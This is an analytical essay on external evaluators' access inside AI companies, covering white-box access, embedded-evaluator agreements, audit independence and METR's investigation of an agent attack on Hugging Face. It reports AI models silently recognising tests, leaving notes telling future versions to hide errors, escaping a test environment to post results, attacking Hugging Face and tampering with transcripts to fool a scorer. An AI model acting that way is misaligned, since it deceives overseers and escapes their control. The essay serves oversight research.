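White-box access covers a model's weights and its activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. Stephen Casper and colleagues made the first full case for it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), arguing that it lets auditors attack a model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. They also argued for "outside-the-box" access to training methods, data, documents and internal test results.

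Evidence on evaluation awareness has strengthened their case. Anthropic searched the activations of its Mythos Preview model for signs that it recognised a test without saying so, and found them at a rate of 6.5 per cent. The model wrote about the possibility at a rate of only 0.8 per cent, so an evaluator who relied on its written reasoning would have missed most of these cases. Anthropic found unspoken signs of recognition 16 per cent of the time with a newer method that translates activations into words.

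Researchers can also change the activations. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns connected with recognising tests in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tools as a company's own staff, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need them. This seems fair, because if Anthropic's researchers had to suppress test recognition to trust their own results, an outsider who can't do the same can't properly check them.

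Researchers may still misinterpret a pattern in the activations, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model was unaware. Evaluators also can't tell from the weights which rewards produced a behaviour.

### Looking at how the company trained and used it

Apollo's first claim is about past training, so testing the finished model can't settle it. An evaluator with access to checkpoints can run the same test on each one to find out when a behaviour appeared. It can then read the model's attempts at training tasks from just before that point and see what the scorer rewarded. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, records of reinforcement-learning runs that include rewards and available reasoning, and the ability to query checkpoints.

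OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes that told its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. In July 2026, Apollo found that the kind of reinforcement learning companies use for real products makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe the scorer rewards. Both results are good reasons to examine the rewards directly, though neither proves that training rewarded subversion.

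Training data also help an evaluator interpret good behaviour. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, who gives the example of testing whether a model resists being shut down. Only someone with the training data can tell whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test. Even with the data, an evaluator may overlook a reward that encouraged subversion indirectly, or receive records from the wrong runs. Apollo will see only the models and periods it has agreed on with OpenAI.

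The third claim, about internal use, covers models that outsiders may never be able to test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that had instructions to keep its benchmark results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. An evaluator can learn about such an episode only from the company's logs, incident reports or staff.

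METR's 2025 review of Anthropic shows what documents and interviews can add. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its risk report, a critical review by an internal team, sample data from its tests and written answers to a checklist. METR then followed up on gaps through written questions and calls with staff. It asked how Anthropic had checked how accurate its monitors were, what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. An outsider who could only query the finished model would not have known to ask about the persona.

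The exchange also improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of METR's review raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version raised three significant issues and nine minor ones, because Anthropic had addressed some of the earlier issues. METR agreed with the report's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

METR asked how far training might have put pressure on the chain of thought, which is important for Apollo's fourth claim. If the scorer penalised reasoning that looked suspicious, the model may have learned to leave it out, and evaluators could then conclude very little from clean reasoning. Staff may be able to answer METR's question faster than evaluators could with any test.

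Interviews have limits too, since people forget things, protect colleagues or don't know what happened in other teams. Messages that staff wrote at the time are often better evidence than what they remember later. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also wants evaluators to see staff messages on Slack, which none of OpenAI's new assessors can do.

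A review of this kind can go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. An evaluator who stays on can watch a decision as the company makes it and revisit a question when new evidence turns up. Staying also gives evaluators time to understand complicated systems. METR and Redwood Research had three weeks and access to code and documentation for the review that exposed flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. Such flaws also matter for the fourth claim, because readable reasoning doesn't help if the monitors never receive it.

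### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face shows how much evaluators can do with deep access and little time. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and roughly 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. They also questioned nine researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

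With this material METR could establish why the agents attacked, which nobody could have learned from Hugging Face's servers alone. It also found that agents had tampered with the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the record showed one command where the agent had run another. The cases METR found were small trials. The agents discussed the tampering openly in their reasoning, and they meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. This gives some support to Apollo's fourth claim, although METR could not rule out having missed subtler tampering.

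Return visits gave the investigators a much broader sample of transcripts. For the first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this left gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by searching for any agent that had used the main board. If the investigators had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have had to judge the agents from a sample picked largely for its connection to the attack.

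The investigators still couldn't check a lot. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model, which the investigators could not query because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had to request data because they could not search OpenAI's systems. The agreement excluded the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training, which began in May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, so the investigation provides almost no evidence about Apollo's first claim. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

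The amount of data was itself a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of their mistakes went unnoticed for a while. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One copy failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it used stolen credentials to submit a disguised change to a Hugging Face project. METR caught that error but could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it elsewhere. To solve this problem, the investigators needed more time or analysis tools they had better reason to trust, rather than more data.

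### Secrets, theft and cost

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that companies worry evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. The worry is reasonable. METR examined the passages that Anthropic had removed from its 2025 report and agreed that some, such as details of how Anthropic filters its training data, would plausibly have helped competitors. Having evaluators work on the company's premises reduces the risk. The METR and Redwood researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. But evaluators will still remember what they saw, so a company will probably want to keep its most valuable methods from anyone who might later work for a competitor.

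Theft of a model's weights would be worse, but white-box evaluation doesn't require giving evaluators a copy. They can run their analyses on the company's own machines. Apollo suggests using isolated environments and providing versions of the model in which evaluators can reduce its ability to recognize tests. It admits that researchers still have to work out the technical details. Each additional account also gives a thief another possible way in.

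Attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access only to models anyone can pay to use. In the other, they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. A stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would be far more dangerous, and evaluators need that kind of access for their strongest tests.

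Evaluators can also cause accidents. In 2026 the contractor Irregular ran misconfigured tests, and an error in setting up a hacking test may let a model reach real computers. Strict rules about who may see a model don't prevent such accidents. Evaluators need test environments as secure as the ones they expect from developers, and somebody should check them before a test begins.

These incidents are reasons to keep the riskiest access on the developer's premises, but weak reasons to refuse it. OpenAI's agents got out of the company's own test environment, so denying outside evaluators access would not have prevented the worst accident of the year.

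Deep access is expensive for a small non-profit but not for a frontier developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of even the most thorough kind of audit at several million dollars a year, though it describes its estimates as very uncertain. The demands on a company's experts' time may be a greater burden than the money. The researchers who could best answer METR's questions in August were also investigating the attack for OpenAI.

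### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues group kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, auditors largely take the company's word for what they can't see. At the fourth, they assume the company may be trying hard to deceive them.

| Level | Typical access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost | Feasible (as of January 2026) |
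|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, its reasoning and a few internal documents, over weeks or a few months | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Some access to internals, samples of training logs, incident records and staff interviews, over months | Hidden training runs, and problems outside the samples | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
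| 3, high | White-box access to all models, training data and internal messages about safety, over several years | Sabotaged monitoring systems, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections, continuously | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

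When Brundage and colleagues gave dates for the third and fourth levels, they assumed that large investments in the necessary technology would begin soon. They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Apollo's work at OpenAI seems to fall between those two levels. It includes access to training records and lasts for months, but its scope is narrow and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to.

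The access auditors need to verify a slowdown depends on the commitment they are checking. At the second level, they could check Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one by interviewing researchers and reading a sample of logs. They would probably catch careless violations but could easily miss a small team that used the model in secret. To confirm that a company had kept to a limit on computing power, auditors would need the third level, because they would have to account for all its major training runs. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the US and China may need the fourth level, because each side would expect the other to cheat.

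## The terms on which evaluators now work inside AI companies

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. By late November METR had something close to that at Anthropic, but no evaluator had it at OpenAI.

The two companies also promised that evaluators could publish freely. Amodei wrote that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". This would be a large change. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about its June tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither phrase specifies who decides what counts as a trade secret, which the companies and evaluators argued about for part of October.

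### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures. One is independent evaluation, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's September report on the signing describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

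The Accord contains no rules for how the reviews should work, according to The Indian Express. A company could therefore claim to comply by hiring a consultancy for a narrow review that nobody outside reads. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its own evaluators in November, it said they supported its commitments under the Accord. thezvi finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, much stronger promise.

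As of late November, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia did not appear to have announced any embedded evaluators. Google and Meta had, however, already admitted an outside evaluator for a month, when they, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that companies use internally.

### The argument over publication

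Reuters first reported the dispute, in an article that The Indian Express carried. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Ideas for keeping secrets from rivals included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

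Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what is confidential, such a clause gives it close to a veto over what the evaluator publishes, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential at first.

Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Neither reply really contradicts the report, because Anthropic confirmed that it wanted a veto over new evaluators'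 reports, and a company can remove a great deal through redaction without approving the full text. By 8 October, one source said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

METR published its own proposed terms on 14 October. According to CNA, they include private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR also wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

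These terms address ways a company could weaken a report without changing its conclusions. Staff may speak less openly if a manager is listening, and a warning about a model may be useless if it is published after the model's successor is released. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had already signed a public letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

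Good terms can't stop evaluators from softening their own reports. When METR and Redwood Research wrote about the attack on Hugging Face, they changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, they had left out nothing important to their conclusions. But they admitted that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced their drafting and editing.

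### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR employees the access Amodei had promised. They have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

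The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture (the design of the neural network). Not seeing customer data hinders them little in most investigations. Not seeing privileged information could hinder them more if a company had its lawyers lead the inquiry into an incident, since much of that work might then be privileged. Companies have more reason to do this when they face lawsuits. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general counted as 80 incidents of lost control.

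Architecture can also matter for safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, evaluators would need to know before relying on its chain of thought. Anthropic is worried about leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. The company says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes really justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

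Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories that the two have defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what it removed. The six work under enforceable agreements and may not share what they learn with the rest of METR, including colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

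METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| 2 | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact | None announced |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Afterwards, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, will test models and check whether they behave as intended, but in October its terms were still under discussion. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

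A trial period is a sensible way to test whether a new evaluator can keep secrets and do competent work. But Anthropic decides who moves up from the first tier, so an evaluator there has a reason not to annoy the company. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by publishing the criteria for promotion or letting someone else apply them.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task, and the terms differ.

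Apollo Research has the largest announced team, with six people. The team will publish one report on whether training encouraged subversion and another on tests, internal use and the model's reasoning. *Mother Jones* reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run and sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on the test's scope.

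Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating). Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A longer assessment should follow in early 2027.

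Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will monitor OpenAI's training runs and help debug them. It will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it would do little to help outsiders judge the company.

Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

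Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitors failed for a week during an important training run. If the logs show a gap, Apollo can publish the finding even if OpenAI objects. If no record exists, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm the claim before publishing it. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong, but it gives OpenAI the most control when an employee's word is the only evidence. Readers who learn that OpenAI refused to confirm a claim won't know whether it was false or just embarrassing. It would be better to let Apollo publish such a claim as unconfirmed, with OpenAI's reply beside it.

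Apollo's team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and is not on OpenAI's approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio. That could easily deter someone who wants to report a problem in confidence. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. thezvi, who reports the firings, expects them to make other staff more cautious, whether or not they were justified.

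All three regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He asked colleagues why those talks were happening, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI says that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. They do see the raw reasoning and training checkpoints, which outside evaluators seldom see. But their access to staff is narrower than the employee-like access Altman promised, because employees can talk to colleagues without the company's permission.

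### Where the arrangements differ most

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail, so they appear here beside those of the two six-person teams.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, with three excluded categories | Selected models, checkpoints and records | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts |
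| Staff interviews | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Approved staff; OpenAI must know about others | Approved researchers |
| Veto | None over risks, incidents or practices | Over staff information that Apollo can't establish independently | Over results on models used only internally |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may criticise the choices | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
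| Duration | Ongoing, with no end date reported | Four months | Six weeks, then about eight more planned for 2027 |
| After a bad finding | METR can publish it; Anthropic decides what to do | Apollo can publish it within the limits above; OpenAI decides what to do | The full report goes to a board committee; OpenAI decides what to do |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most serious restriction in the table. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal research model. If Transluce had examined that model beforehand and found the danger, it could have warned the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee but not the public. The committee will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can also approach it about disputes. This is a safeguard if the committee acts, but outsiders will have trouble finding out whether it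 did.

The scope of evaluators' work matters as much as their access for verifying a slowdown. METR can publish findings about Anthropic's practices, so it could in principle report whether Anthropic observes its 14-day waiting period. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Even if all four evaluators find nothing wrong, a rival will not know whether OpenAI is keeping a promise to slow down.

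### Are evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic repeats Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Banks and AI companies both know their own risks better than any outsider does. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

Bank examiners have legal authority, so a bank can't choose its examiners, limit them to approved employees or end the examination after six weeks. If they find something dangerous, the regulator can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its managers. METR, by contrast, works under a contract with Anthropic, which agreed to every term. If Anthropic ignored a warning, METR could publish the warning or quit, but it couldn't make Anthropic stop training a model unless a law gave evaluators that power.

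Evaluators such as METR have one advantage over bank examiners, which is that they can publish their findings. Regulators normally keep a bank's examination report confidential, partly to avoid a run on the bank. Publicity is METR's main means of pressure, so each redaction weakens it. While a bank examiner can still act through the regulator when a report stays secret, an evaluator who can't publish the important evidence has few other ways to apply pressure.

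Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He notes that large banks get bigger teams, with staff who rotate and procedures that have been examined over decades.

A rough calculation supports him. Anthropic's own staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs in July. If each of METR's six people read one run every ten minutes for eight hours a day, they would get through 288 a day and need about 490 working days, or nearly two years, to read them all. The longest transcripts would likely take more than ten minutes each.

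The six-person team can find common problems quickly without reading every run, provided that it chooses the sample and recognises what it sees. If one run in 100 contains a certain kind of misbehaviour, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case, and the team could read that many in little more than a day. If the rate is one in 10,000, the team would need to read about 30,000 runs for the same chance, which would take roughly five months. It therefore needs searches or AI assistants to find rare problems, which may include the most dangerous ones.

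AI assistants made mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation, so they can't yet fully substitute for more people. More evaluators would help, as would letting them choose to examine the areas where a company's own checks are weakest.

### The first reports

The embedded teams have published very little, if anything. METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report is dated 20 October, only five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so METR probably did most of the work earlier. Transluce's six weeks will end in mid-January 2027 and Apollo's four months in mid-March at the earliest.

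METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best guide to what such reports may look like. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the study with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

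METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop AI research from speeding up further.

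This gap is serious because METR reported seeing no sign of significant bottlenecks, which is one of the main reasons to fear that recursive self-improvement is close. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might read it differently if they could examine it.

*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is good if the aim is to slow the industry down. But it also covers the information most valuable to Anthropic, so readers can't tell how much each reason contributed to the redactions. A second evaluator with the same access could check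 the redacted evidence without giving it to competitors.

Despite these gaps, the public learned things from METR that Anthropic had not disclosed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

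The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of research as a warning sign. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

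METR's estimate also relied on models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up. Under Transluce's terms at OpenAI, METR could not have published the results for those three models.

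## Are the evaluators independent?

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's November findings, so readers have to take METR's word for them. How far they should do so depends partly on METR's independence. An evaluator is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in its findings can reward or punish it for them. That depends on five things:

- *Selection:* who chooses the evaluator.
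- *Payment:* who pays for the work, and whether the amount depends on the result.
- *Termination:* who can end the work or refuse to renew it.
- *Publication:* who decides what the public may read.
- *Ties:* shares, past or future jobs, and personal relationships that give the evaluator an interest in the result.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. That is reassuring, but readers can't know whether Anthropic's veto power made the reviewers more cautious in their first draft.

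*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's test for conflicts of interest. Staff imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less. The test measures how much outsiders could reasonably trust an assessment, so an honest evaluator can fail it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

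In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Normally each plant hires and pays its own auditor. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

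Under the old system, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and didn't let a firm audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, well below the cost of taking the required measurements, and many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

The new system had four parts:

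- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

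Near the end of the second year, the engineers repeated readings at plants in both groups and found that many of the readings auditors had reported under the old system were false. For particulate matter (dust and soot), 73 per cent of the auditors' readings under that system were just below the legal limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it. The engineers found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit under the old system, and about 5 per cent under the new one.

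Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution, and were more truthful, at the plants that hadn't chosen or paid them, so a few unusually dishonest firms cannot explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, the plants in the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings are capped. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

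The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor. Checks would be less effective if auditors still won customers by being lenient, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the measurements. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own.

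### Credit ratings and Enron

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds usually paid the agencies that rated them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study in which one agency's internal surveillance team judged securities backed by pools of debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side did. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Another study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

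Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had even more to lose from displeasing a client. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron, which had hidden its debts using accounts that Andersen approved, collapsed the next year. Selling other services can double what an auditor stands to lose by offending a client, though the fees don't prove that Andersen went easy on Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they may sell to the companies they audit, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

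### How AI evaluators support themselves

METR depends on donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes an earlier large grant, of which METR's share was about $17 million. METR takes no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, and it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Its supporters include large foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

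No developer could bankrupt METR by refusing to pay it. But the companies give METR significant free use of their models, and they control access to unreleased models and internal records, which donors can't buy. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", according to The Indian Express. For example, worry about deterring future invitations influenced METR's Hugging Face report.

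METR is in a stronger position than it once was. It has explained that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit. Confidentiality agreements covered all of that work, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect a release. Anthropic now lets METR publish its findings and criticise redactions, but could decline to renew the arrangement.

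Apollo Research does the opposite and generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it. These rules stop a company from paying for a particular conclusion, but the company can still hire a less critical evaluator next time. Auditors in Gujarat faced the same risk of being replaced until the new system removed it.

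Faculty has a more serious potential conflict through its owner, Accenture. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to help large businesses adopt Claude, which includes training about 30,000 Accenture employees. A Faculty report that damaged confidence in Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Andersen had a similar conflict, because its consulting income gave it another reason to please Enron. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical". Anthropic could make Faculty's independence easier to believe by publishing its terms with Faculty and requiring a barrier between Faculty's evaluators and Accenture's sales staff.

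Hugging Face, which CNA reported was in talks with Anthropic, might have conflicts of interest both for and against Anthropic. The Next Web reported in September that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it would lose money if an evaluation led to a long halt in training. But Hugging Face hosts open-weight models that compete with Claude, which might give it a reason to be harsh.

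Government institutes such as Britain's AISI and America's CAISI don't depend on a developer for money or future business, but they need its permission to test an unreleased model. That gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and their governments may also want it to invest in their countries. AISI also helps fund METR, so the two organizations' findings aren't fully independent of each other.

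### Jobs, shares and donors

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has written a standard for independent evaluation called AEF-1. Its checklist covers whether anyone working on an evaluation is employed by the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that this misses people who have just left the company, recently advised it, or hope to join it.

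He cites METR's disclosures for its November assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR still answered "No" on simultaneous employment. The disclosure let readers take the conflict into account, but METR could have avoided the conflict by removing the evaluator from the work. A job offer can be worth more to an individual than any evaluation fee is to the organisation, and METR's refusal to take company money doesn't remove that incentive.

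Past employment is harder to judge. Bak-Coleman points to a former OpenAI employee who joined METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI. Excluding all former employees could make evaluations worse, because few people have the skills to evaluate frontier models, and someone who has worked inside a company may know where problems are likely to be. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks contributors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. With a similar rule for evaluators, readers would learn about recent jobs without anyone being excluded.

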